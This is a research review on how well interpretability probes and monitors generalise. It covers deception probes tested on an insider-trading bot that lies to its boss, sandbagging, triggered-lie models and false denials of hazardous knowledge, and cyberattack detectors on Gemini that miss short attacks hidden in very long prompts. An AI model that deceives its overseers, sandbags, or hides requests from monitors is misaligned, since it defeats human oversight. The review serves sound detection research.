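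In a second experiment, on 79 models that turn English statements into questions, the relevant head was a weaker sign of which rule a model followed. Of the models with the head, 76% followed the grammatical rule instead of a simpler one based on word order. The reported figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 models also followed the grammatical rule.

Li and colleagues argue that a pattern can predict behavior without causing it. In the parentheses models, one common type of head was associated with following the nesting rule, yet flattening the models' attention made them follow the rule more closely. This reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by how they act on the new strings. When they classify heads by how they act on familiar strings, as they do for the prediction, flattening attention tends to make the models follow the rule less closely, as one would expect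 if the heads caused the behavior.

The other ablation result is more worrying for circuit research, because it suggests that a component that looks dispensable in the original test may matter a great deal elsewhere. Flattening attention in the parentheses models barely changed accuracy on familiar strings (0.6% on average) but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

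In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer a given prompt correctly. In the indirect object task, the model has to work out whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues used DAS to find the activations that hold this position, then copied those activations from a new prompt into prompts that the model had already answered correctly. If the new prompt calls for the first name, the model's answer to each of the other prompts should become the first name in that prompt. The more reliably this happens, the more likely the model is to have solved the new prompt.

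Replacing the English names with Chinese ones reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. The method still separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. The best score based on the model's confidence reached 0.767, and an ordinary probe on the last word of the prompt reached 0.607. When the researchers reworded the template instead, the probe fell from 0.822 on the original prompts to 0.444, which is worse than chance.

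The method did best on eight of the ten kinds of change tested across five tasks. It requires some prior knowledge of how the model solves the task, and none of the changes altered the task itself. It was also less impressive on the task most like a safeguard, in which the model was told to hide its knowledge of Harry Potter. With longer passages it scored 0.860, while one version of the confidence score reached 0.931. When the researchers reworded the request, the method scored 0.772 and that version of the confidence score did no better than chance.

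Huang and colleagues conclude that features with a causal role are the most robust predictors. Their apparent disagreement with Li and colleagues arises because the two studies were predicting different things. Li and colleagues compared many models, and a side effect of learning a rule can reveal which models learned it. Huang and colleagues compared prompts within one model, where it helps to check whether the usual mechanism is working. Someone assessing a single deployed model is closer to the second situation, and rarely has hundreds of similar models to compare.

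*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared sums written in digits with the same sums in verbal formats. Models almost always failed on a verbal problem when they did not use their circuit for digits, and sometimes failed even when they did. Checking whether a model uses that circuit therefore predicts failure more reliably than success.

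## Deception probes on kinds of lying they were not trained on

Researchers mostly train deception probes on lies they asked models to tell, so the probes have to work on kinds of lying absent from their training data. The lies that would matter most for safety are those in which a model misleads its developers in pursuit of a goal they never intended, and researchers have no agreed set of examples of them.

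### Building a probe from two instructions

Much of the research builds on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train this kind of probe:

1. Take a short statement of fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
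2. Insert it as the model's reply to two different instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person.
3. Drop the last five tokens of the reply. The probe then sees little more than "The blue whale is the", so it can't learn from whether the statement ends up true or false.
4. Record the activations for the remaining tokens at one layer.
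5. Fit a linear classifier (logistic regression) that predicts from the activations which instruction the model received.

The classifier computes

P(dishonest) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. The words of the reply are the same in both versions, so the probe can only learn from the effect of the instruction. The hope is that a model told to deceive and a model that deceives unprompted have something in common internally.

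Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on more elaborate lies. In one scenario, described by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, the model plays a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, it can then lie when its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another, called sandbagging, the model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios like these. It also sometimes flagged completely honest replies as deceptive, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

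The method worked less well on Gemma 2 9B, where Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of instructions and got an AUROC of 0.518 for sandbagging, barely above chance. Both the probe and the lies came from a different model, so it is hard to tell which change caused the weaker result.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test detectors on a wider range of lies. Four open-weight models wrote its 72,863 lies and honest replies. A statement counts as a lie if the model believes it is false, and the researchers take its belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie.

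The datasets differ in what the model lies about and why. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report how well the benchmark's own probe, which also learns from honest and dishonest instructions, ranked the replies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

| Dataset | What the model lies about | Why it lies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, such as whether it is human | The prompt encourages it | 1.00 |
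| Instructed deception | Facts about the world | The prompt encourages it | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | What it knew when it traded | The prompt encourages it | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | Researchers fine-tuned it to keep the secret | 0.45 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | Nobody asks it to lie, but the true answer could help someone do harm | 0.41 |
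| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | As above | 0.12 |

A seventh dataset comes from models fine-tuned to answer falsely when a trigger appears.

The probe did well on datasets where the prompt encourages lying and badly on the others. A probe that had learned to recognise an instruction to deceive would produce this pattern, but the six datasets also differ in many other ways. The benchmark flags replies whose probe scores pass a threshold, which is set to flag 1% of a model's replies to ordinary instructions. At this threshold, probes trained on pairs of instructions were near chance on most of the datasets.

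The activations do contain the missing information. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) asked Mistral-Small-3.1-24B whether its last reply was deceptive and trained a probe on the activations that followed. After training on half of the knowledge reports, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the other half. An ordinary probe trained on other kinds of lie scored 0.13.

A language model that reads the transcripts was the strongest detector on the benchmark overall, but it could not detect the lies in the knowledge reports. When the tested model says it doesn't know an answer, the transcript contains no evidence of whether it does.

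### The wording of a denial

On the knowledge reports, the benchmark's probe usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues found the same reversal in Mistral and concluded that the internal representation of a plain fabrication is inverted relative to that of a false denial of hazardous knowledge.

Al Zami and colleagues report results that cast doubt on this explanation. The benchmark uses Llama's activations at layer 20. A probe trained the same way at layer 40 had an AUROC of 0.936 on the knowledge reports, so the reversal is not a fixed property of such lies. But moving to layer 40 reduced the AUROC for insider trading from 0.93 to 0.338. And although the layer-40 probe ranked the knowledge reports well, it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

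Much of the variation may come from wording. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are claims not to know the answer, whereas most of its honest replies are claims to know it. A rule that only checks for a claim not to know would score 0.916 without reading any activations. Random directions in the activations can also score well on this dataset. Al Zami and colleagues tried 1,000 of them at layer 40, and the top 2.5% scored 0.926 or more.

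They therefore compared only replies consisting of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The layer-40 probe scored 0.779, compared with 0.733 for the best 2.5% of random directions. Some signal remains when the wording is fixed, but it is much weaker than 0.936 suggests. The remaining signal may also reflect differences between the questions, because the model denies knowledge of different things in the two groups.

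### Which lies to train on

Moustafa and colleagues found that training on more kinds of lie did not solve the problem. They trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions and a mixture of all three, then tested them at two layers on four of the benchmark's datasets. At the shallower layer, exaggerations were the best training data for the convincing game, fabrications for the multiple-choice questions, and omissions for the knowledge reports. At the deeper layer, fabrications were best for the convincing game and omissions for both harm-pressure datasets. The mixture was never best. Neither more complex classifiers nor SAE features gave a consistent improvement. The lack of a clearly best training set is informative, although the exact order deserves little weight without significance tests.

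Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the set of facts for only 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The comparison suggests that the choice of facts hardly matters, but it can't separate an intention to deceive from the role of a deceptive person, because the instructions introduce both.

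In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not. They suggest that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

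The probes in this line of work also learn mostly from text that the model did not write, which researchers call off-policy data (the model's own replies are on-policy). Al Zami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues in which off-policy training made probes generalise worse. This probably matters more for deception than for a behaviour that is visible in the text, such as rudeness. When researchers insert a false statement as the model's reply, the model never chose to deceive anyone, so its activations may contain no sign of such a choice.

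Al Zami and colleagues found results consistent with this. A probe trained on 3,285 of Llama's own replies, about half of them lies, averaged 0.878 over the five benchmark datasets that don't require fine-tuning, compared with 0.778 for the probe trained on instruction pairs. The training sets also differed in size and in the situations they covered, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the text. On the denials with identical wording, the probe trained on Llama's own replies did worse (0.686 against 0.779).

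### Truth probes and unfamiliar text

Some lie detectors depend on a simpler property, a difference in how the model represents true and false statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, tested how well this difference persists under superficial changes to the statements. The researchers added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences in the style of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated them into French and Spanish.

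For each change, they trained new probes on the altered statements. If a probe trained on ordinary sentences fails on altered ones, the problem might be the probe. When a new probe trained on the altered statements also fails, the true and false statements have probably become harder to separate in the activations.

To measure how unfamiliar a text was, they used perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

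where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and more surprising text has a higher perplexity.

On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached AUROCs of at least 0.96. Scores fell as the statements' perplexity rose, both on this data and on three harder datasets. With the non-linear probe, scores fell very little for Gemma-3 4B and most for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. The decline was about as steep on questions that the 8B model normally answers correctly, so a good benchmark score did not indicate a more robust representation.

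Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because translation reduced AUROC sharply without measurably raising perplexity. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes failed on negated sentences, but the non-linear probe did as well as before once Haller and colleagues trained it on such sentences. The earlier failures therefore seem to have come from the probes.

These changes are cruder than what most users would write. Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, which they consider hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. The study also defines truth by the facts rather than by what the model believes, so it provides only indirect evidence about lie detection.

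### Attempts to close the gap

Several methods make probes transfer better. To compare them, one can calculate how far each moves a probe from its original AUROC towards a ceiling:

share of gap closed = (new − original) / (ceiling − original)

| Change to the probe | Tested on | Original | New | Ceiling | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use selected components of the activations | Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
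| Use selected components of the activations | Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |
| Choose one better pair of instructions | Ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.721 | about 0.99 | about 10% |
| Choose the best pair for each dataset afterwards | Ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 | about 0.99 | about 35% |
| Contrast deceptive and honest personas | Six datasets, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.732 | 0.916 | 0.983 | 73% |

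The rows use different kinds of ceiling. For the selected components, the ceiling comes from a search that used labelled examples from the test dataset. For the other rows, it is the approximate score of probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

The first method comes from Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in role-play scenarios. Using principal component analysis, they kept the 100 directions along which activations vary most, then used the test data to search for smaller sets of these components. With some sets of 8 to 15 components, a probe trained only on role-play performed almost as well as one trained on the test dataset. Most of these components were not ones the original probe relied on.

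Yoo and Skapars then looked for useful components without using the test data. A language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the difference, and rated how well it would carry over to other situations. Training on the 19 components that received the highest rating in two rounds produced the gains in the table. The much smaller gain on sandbagging is a concern, because Yoo and Skapars consider that dataset the least like the training data. They used one model and one training dataset, and did not check whether the components affect the model's behaviour.

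Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. On questions where a model knows the facts but lies under pressure, instructions about that kind of lying raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. On the convincing game, the best instructions added only 0.001 to a score of 0.984.

The 35% in the table is optimistic because it relies on choosing the best probe after seeing the results. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. In a further test, they generated examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8. They advise developers to train a probe for the kind of deception that worries them. This is sensible for a known threat, but developers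 who don't know how a model might deceive can't follow the advice.

The persona method uses no labelled lies. The model plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. Researchers average its activations for each character and calculate

d = mean(deceptive characters) − mean(honest characters)

A reply scores higher the further its activations lie along the direction d. Al Zami and colleagues added characters who falsely deny knowing something, along with honest counterparts. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the resulting direction transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset. It did worse in Qwen2.5-72B (0.453 against 0.559), even after they got Qwen to stay in character more often.

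It is unclear whether this direction represents deception. Adding randomly chosen characters to a direction built from other random characters produced as large a gain about one time in six. When the knowledge reports were left out, a direction that contrasts flatterers with blunt critics, and involves no deceptive characters, transferred slightly better than the new one (0.936 against 0.917). On Llama's denials with identical wording, the new direction scored 0.721, which is within the range of scores for random directions.

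For these denials, Al Zami and colleagues built a separate knowledge direction. They asked 60 questions the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, and inserted the same denial after each. The difference between the two sets of activations should indicate whether the model knows the answer. On identically worded replies, this direction scored clearly above the random range for Llama (0.793 against 0.733) and Mistral (0.840 against 0.755), and narrowly above it for Qwen. It failed for Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. The ordinary layer-40 probe did about as well on Llama.

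None of these methods detected lies reliably. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, all six detectors missed more than half of the lies on each of the four models. They also tested a combination of the persona and knowledge directions on eight datasets from a public lie-detection competition. It averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th among 30 entries, while an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs averaged 0.784 and would have placed fifth. In the competition's track for methods with access to activations, the winning entry prompted the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

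### Deciding which replies are deceptive

All these scores depend on the labels. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Chughtai, who also co-wrote the Apollo Research paper, argue that labelling is the main bottleneck in the field. Strategic deception is hard to recognise from the text alone, unlike a request for help with a cyberattack. It means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so labelling it requires judging what the model believes and what its goals are. Different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour.

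Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on animals, between behaviour that merely misleads and behaviour intended to change what someone believes. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance alone. A dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner will think. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably resembles the dog. Researchers could test this by changing what the model believes about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

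Role-play makes deception labels harder to interpret. In MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, one prompt casts the model as a US Secret Service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as in a short story. Asked who might write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience, so a probe for deceptive intent might be right not to flag such responses. The same doubt applies to the insider trading scenario, where the prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha.

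A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini abandon this claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers think the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make its claim to be Qwen honest. They modelled the experiment on the convincing game, the dataset on which the benchmark's probe scored 1.00. The experiment doesn't show that the benchmark's labels are wrong, since the benchmark uses other models and checks their beliefs separately.

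Bad labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. In an early version of the harm-pressure questions, the user says that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon and asks for a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. A probe that scored this reply as honest would be marked wrong, although a model that openly obstructs the user is hardly deceiving them. The benchmark now uses less heavy-handed prompts.

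Liars' Bench avoids some of these difficulties by counting statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Smith and colleagues consider this promising, but point out that researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and decide whether a line of fiction counts as false. They have similar reservations about other ways to get labels:

- **The model's written reasoning.** A model that writes down a plan to mislead someone gives a clear label. But a detector trained on such cases may only learn to recognise written plans, and deception without them would count as honest.
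- **Fine-tuning a model to lie.** Training may create a reflex instead of a strategy. Al Zami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues, who found that existing models of this kind often don't hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. On new models whose beliefs the researchers had verified, detectors that read activations did much worse, while a language model reading the written reasoning still did well.
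- **Deception in ordinary use.** An agent's actions can reveal what it believes, but real situations allow more explanations for the same behaviour, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.

Different kinds of deception may also share no common mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare deception to discovered attacks in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may play them often but find each one through ordinary search, with no internal feature that represents discovered attacks in general. They accept that a detector trained on simple lies might still generalise to strategic deception. But without clear examples of strategic deception to test it on, developers would have little evidence to justify responding to an alarm with a costly step such as pausing deployment.

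## Detectors trained on artificial data and run on real user traffic

Companies have begun to run detectors on live services for personal data and requests for cyberattacks. Both are easier to label than deception, but training data is hard to get because attacks are rare and privacy concerns can stop developers from training on what users write. Developers often train instead on examples written by a language model, or on short ones collected by experts, and hope the detector also works on real user traffic.

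### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations where a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on particular words, so they had it invent pairs of situations, then write messages from people in those situations in different languages, lengths and tones.

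The probes use activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The main probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The same Llama model did somewhat better when prompted to classify the conversations, but this took well over a million times as much computation.

People wrote five of the six datasets, so the probe did carry over from artificial text to human text. The test was still easier than real traffic would be. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers discarded cases it labelled ambiguous and balanced each dataset so half the examples were high-stakes. They also used samples from four of the datasets while developing their methods. On one of the two datasets they held back completely, the probe outperformed every language model except Llama-3.3-70B.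 On the other, which covered mental health, it did worse than all of them, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and recommend probes as a first filter. Adding 32 real, labelled examples from the target dataset clearly improved the probe, and with more examples it overtook the prompted Llama model.

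Some of the probe's mistakes were easy to trigger. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Its score for a request about harassing people fell when a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary came first. No text in these datasets was longer than 4,000 tokens, so little harmless text could surround a dangerous request.

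### How a long prompt hides a short attack

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A probe has to turn all those activations into a single score, and Kramár and colleagues found that the way it does so largely determines whether it works on long prompts. The simplest method is to average:

f_mean = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation for token j, and w is a list of learned weights. An attention probe learns which tokens to count more heavily:

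f_attention = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · yₖ)

Here yⱼ is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it, v scores each token for harmfulness, and q determines its weight. A maximum-based probe keeps only the highest score:

f_max = maxⱼ (v · yⱼ)

The Gemini versions of the attention and maximum probes have several sets of these weights, called heads, and add up the results.

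Suppose each harmful token scores +6, each harmless token scores −2, and the probe flags any prompt whose total is above 0. A ten-token prompt contains five consecutive harmful tokens. A longer prompt contains the same five tokens plus 995 harmless ones. A third prompt has 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores +1 instead of −2. The attention probe gives each harmful token 55 times the weight of any other token.

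| Method | Short attack | Long attack | Harmless long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 5.9 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Highest mean of any ten consecutive tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.7 |

Averaging dilutes the signal from the harmful tokens. Attention runs into the same problem on longer prompts, because the weight each harmful token needs grows with the length of the prompt. In this example, it needs about 66 times the weight of a harmless token at 1,000 tokens and about 60,000 times at 900,000. Taking the maximum detects the attack at any length, but a single token also triggers a false alarm on the harmless prompt.

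The last row is a compromise that McKenzie and colleagues introduced for probes. It looks for a short stretch of text that seems harmful as a whole, so one stray token has less influence. Kramár and colleagues added attention weights inside each ten-token window and used the combined version for most of their further experiments.

### Results on Gemini

The training set had 3,175 examples. Of these, 1,928 were short attacks that cybersecurity experts collected and labelled, and 1,206 were harmless prompts, including real traffic from one Google product with personal information removed. The other 41 were synthetic attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The test used harmless traffic from a different Google product. Neither the training data nor the data for setting thresholds contained long prompts.

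| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe (windows of ten tokens) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
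| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

On short attacks, the first four probes differ by about five percentage points, so a developer who tested only short attacks would have had little warning of how the probes would perform on long ones. The maximum probe would also have looked fine, since it missed 9.51% of short attacks and flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts. A very long prompt gives it many more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would be flagged 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time.

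The results also reverse a ranking from the high-stakes study, where averaging was among the best methods. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public classification datasets, using Gemma-2 9B. Length did not change between training and test there, and the ordinary attention probe did about as well as any of the others. The new designs therefore address one kind of distribution shift, a change in length. They helped less with attacks that emerge over several turns of a conversation, of which the selected probe missed 26.25% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51%.

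Training on long prompts instead gave an ordinary attention probe the lowest weighted error of any probe. But it cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training hardware's memory. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The search independently produced maximum-based designs, and the final design had a weighted error of 2.53%. Because the search used some long prompts to compare candidates, the final design's success on long prompts is less surprising than the selected probe's.

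The researchers built the long attacks in this test themselves by placing short harmful requests before, after or between whole code repositories. They built the harmless long prompts in a similar way from real coding requests, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The test is demanding in length, but it also suits a detector that looks for one short suspicious passage. The selected probe might do much worse if an attacker spread a request thinly through a long document.

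The sample of long attacks may also be small. The paper lists 1,718 of them in the test set, but nearly all the published miss rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231. If the sample was 231 prompts, the selected probe missed 7 long attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14. Chance could explain the gap between 3.03% and 6.06%, but not the much larger gap between 99.13% and 3.03%. On prompts rewritten to get past a detector, every probe and language model still missed some attacks.

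### Comparing probes with language models

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, a variant of their selected probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The probe beats only Flash-Lite, so the table does not support their claim that it outperforms all the language models they tested. Elsewhere in the paper they describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits the table better.

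The stronger claim may come from an earlier version of the metric, which gave missed attacks one fifth as much weight. Under that version, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight missed attacks get. The earlier metric also penalized failure on long prompts very little. The averaging probe missed every long attack and still had a lower error than Flash-Lite, 1.63% compared with 1.78%.

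A developer does not have to choose between the two kinds of detector. In a cascade, the probe scores every request, and the language model reads only those the probe is unsure about:

- If the score is at or below a lower threshold, the system treats the request as harmless.
- If it is at or above an upper threshold, the system treats it as an attack.
- If it is in between, the language model decides.

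The cascade passed fewer than 10% of requests to Flash and achieved a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. This can happen only if the probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller language models, though their cascade did not beat their strongest language model used alone. The exact gain on Gemini is uncertain because the error bars are wide and overlap at most points on the cost curve.

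Kramár and colleagues do not report error rates for the probes Google deployed in Gemini, so the best public evidence is still a test that combines real harmless traffic with collected and constructed attacks.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. A million requests then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests. The selected probe misses 8.58% of short attacks, so it catches about 91. It also flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which makes about 7,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real attacks is

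precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of requests that are attacks, t is the share of attacks caught and f is the false positive rate. With π = 0.0001, t = 0.9142 and f = 0.007, the precision is 1.3%. There are about 77 false alarms for every attack caught.

Recalculating a result for a new population like this assumes that the error rates stay the same, which they may not, because the false positive rate depends on who uses the service. The selected probe raised false alarms on 6.71% of harmless cybersecurity questions, so a product popular with security engineers would have far more false alarms than one that people mostly use to write emails.

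A language model could check the probe's alarms, but how many false alarms it would remove depends on how often the two detectors are wrong about the same prompts, which can't be calculated from their separate error rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash flags 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, and at that rate 21 of the 7,000 false alarms would remain. But prompts that fool the probe probably look more like attacks than the average prompt does, so the rate may be closer to the 14.09% of harmless security questions that Flash wrongly flags. At that rate, nearly 1,000 would remain.

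For half of the alarms to be real attacks, the probe's false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Even verifying a rate that low would be hard, because a probe that achieved it would flag only about three of the 33,132 harmless short prompts in the test set. The attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts, but there were only 812 of them, so its true false positive rate on long prompts could still be as high as about 0.4%.

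Because attacks are rare, the researchers' tenfold weighting of false alarms favors users' convenience over security less than it seems to. Harmless requests outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to one in this example, so a small change in the false positive rate affects a very large number of requests. Per request, the weights imply that missing one attack is roughly as bad as raising 1,000 false alarms.

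High-stakes conversations are presumably much more common than cyberattacks, so false alarms are a milder problem. If a probe catches 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, about 98% of its alarms are correct on a balanced test set. If one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, about 30% of its alarms would be correct.

### Personal data at Rakuten

In 2025, the Japanese technology company Rakuten deployed a detector for personal data in messages to its AI agents. The detector looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese, so that Rakuten can remove them before processing a message further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the two companies built it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

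To protect users' privacy, the developers trained the detector entirely on synthetic messages, which they designed without access to Rakuten's real data. A relatively small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model to produce the detector's activations. This takes extra computation that the Gemini probes don't need. The detector then classifies each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none of them.

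The developers compared probes that read the raw activations with probes that read SAE features. They tested both kinds on synthetic messages like those in training, on a mix that included synthetic messages closer to real ones in format, and on real production data. The main measure was recall, the share of personal data that the detector finds. The SAE-based probes did best among the probes, and their performance dropped considerably less on the real data. Attention probes dropped less than simpler raw-activation probes but still did worse than the SAE-based ones.

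This tests transfer more directly than the Gemini study, because users wrote the positive cases as well as the harmless text. The test also avoids the problem of length, because the system splits every message into overlapping sections of at most 128 tokens. It does this partly because probes can generalise badly to longer texts.

The developers also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the same synthetic data. It matched the SAE-based probes at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and did better when finding at least half of each piece was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues for probes because once a company runs the extra model, it can add detectors for other kinds of content with almost no extra computation and without affecting the existing ones.

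When the developers prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE-based probe on the same model. Larger models performed about as well as the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much.

### Whether SAE features transfer better than raw activations

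Goodfire's developers were surprised that the SAE features helped, because most earlier work had found the opposite. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE-based probes on 113 classification datasets. To imitate a developer choosing among several tools, they picked the best method for each dataset using validation data, then checked whether adding SAE-based probes to the options improved the result on test data. On ordinary datasets, this procedure selected an SAE-based probe 14 times, and average performance fell slightly. The probes gave no meaningful average improvement when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. When some labels were wrong, a direct comparison with logistic regression on raw activations was fairer, and the SAE-based probes did worse.

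Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the inputs of eight datasets, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE-based probes often did worse than logistic regression on the changed inputs. On two of three datasets where the SAE-based probe did badly, removing features that a language model had labeled irrelevant raised its AUROC, by 0.024 and 0.052. Some of the failure therefore came from features that happened to fit the training data.

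Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got a similar result on a task much closer to misuse detection. When they tested probes for harmful intent on user prompts unlike those in the training data, SAE-based probes did worse than linear probes on raw activations. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

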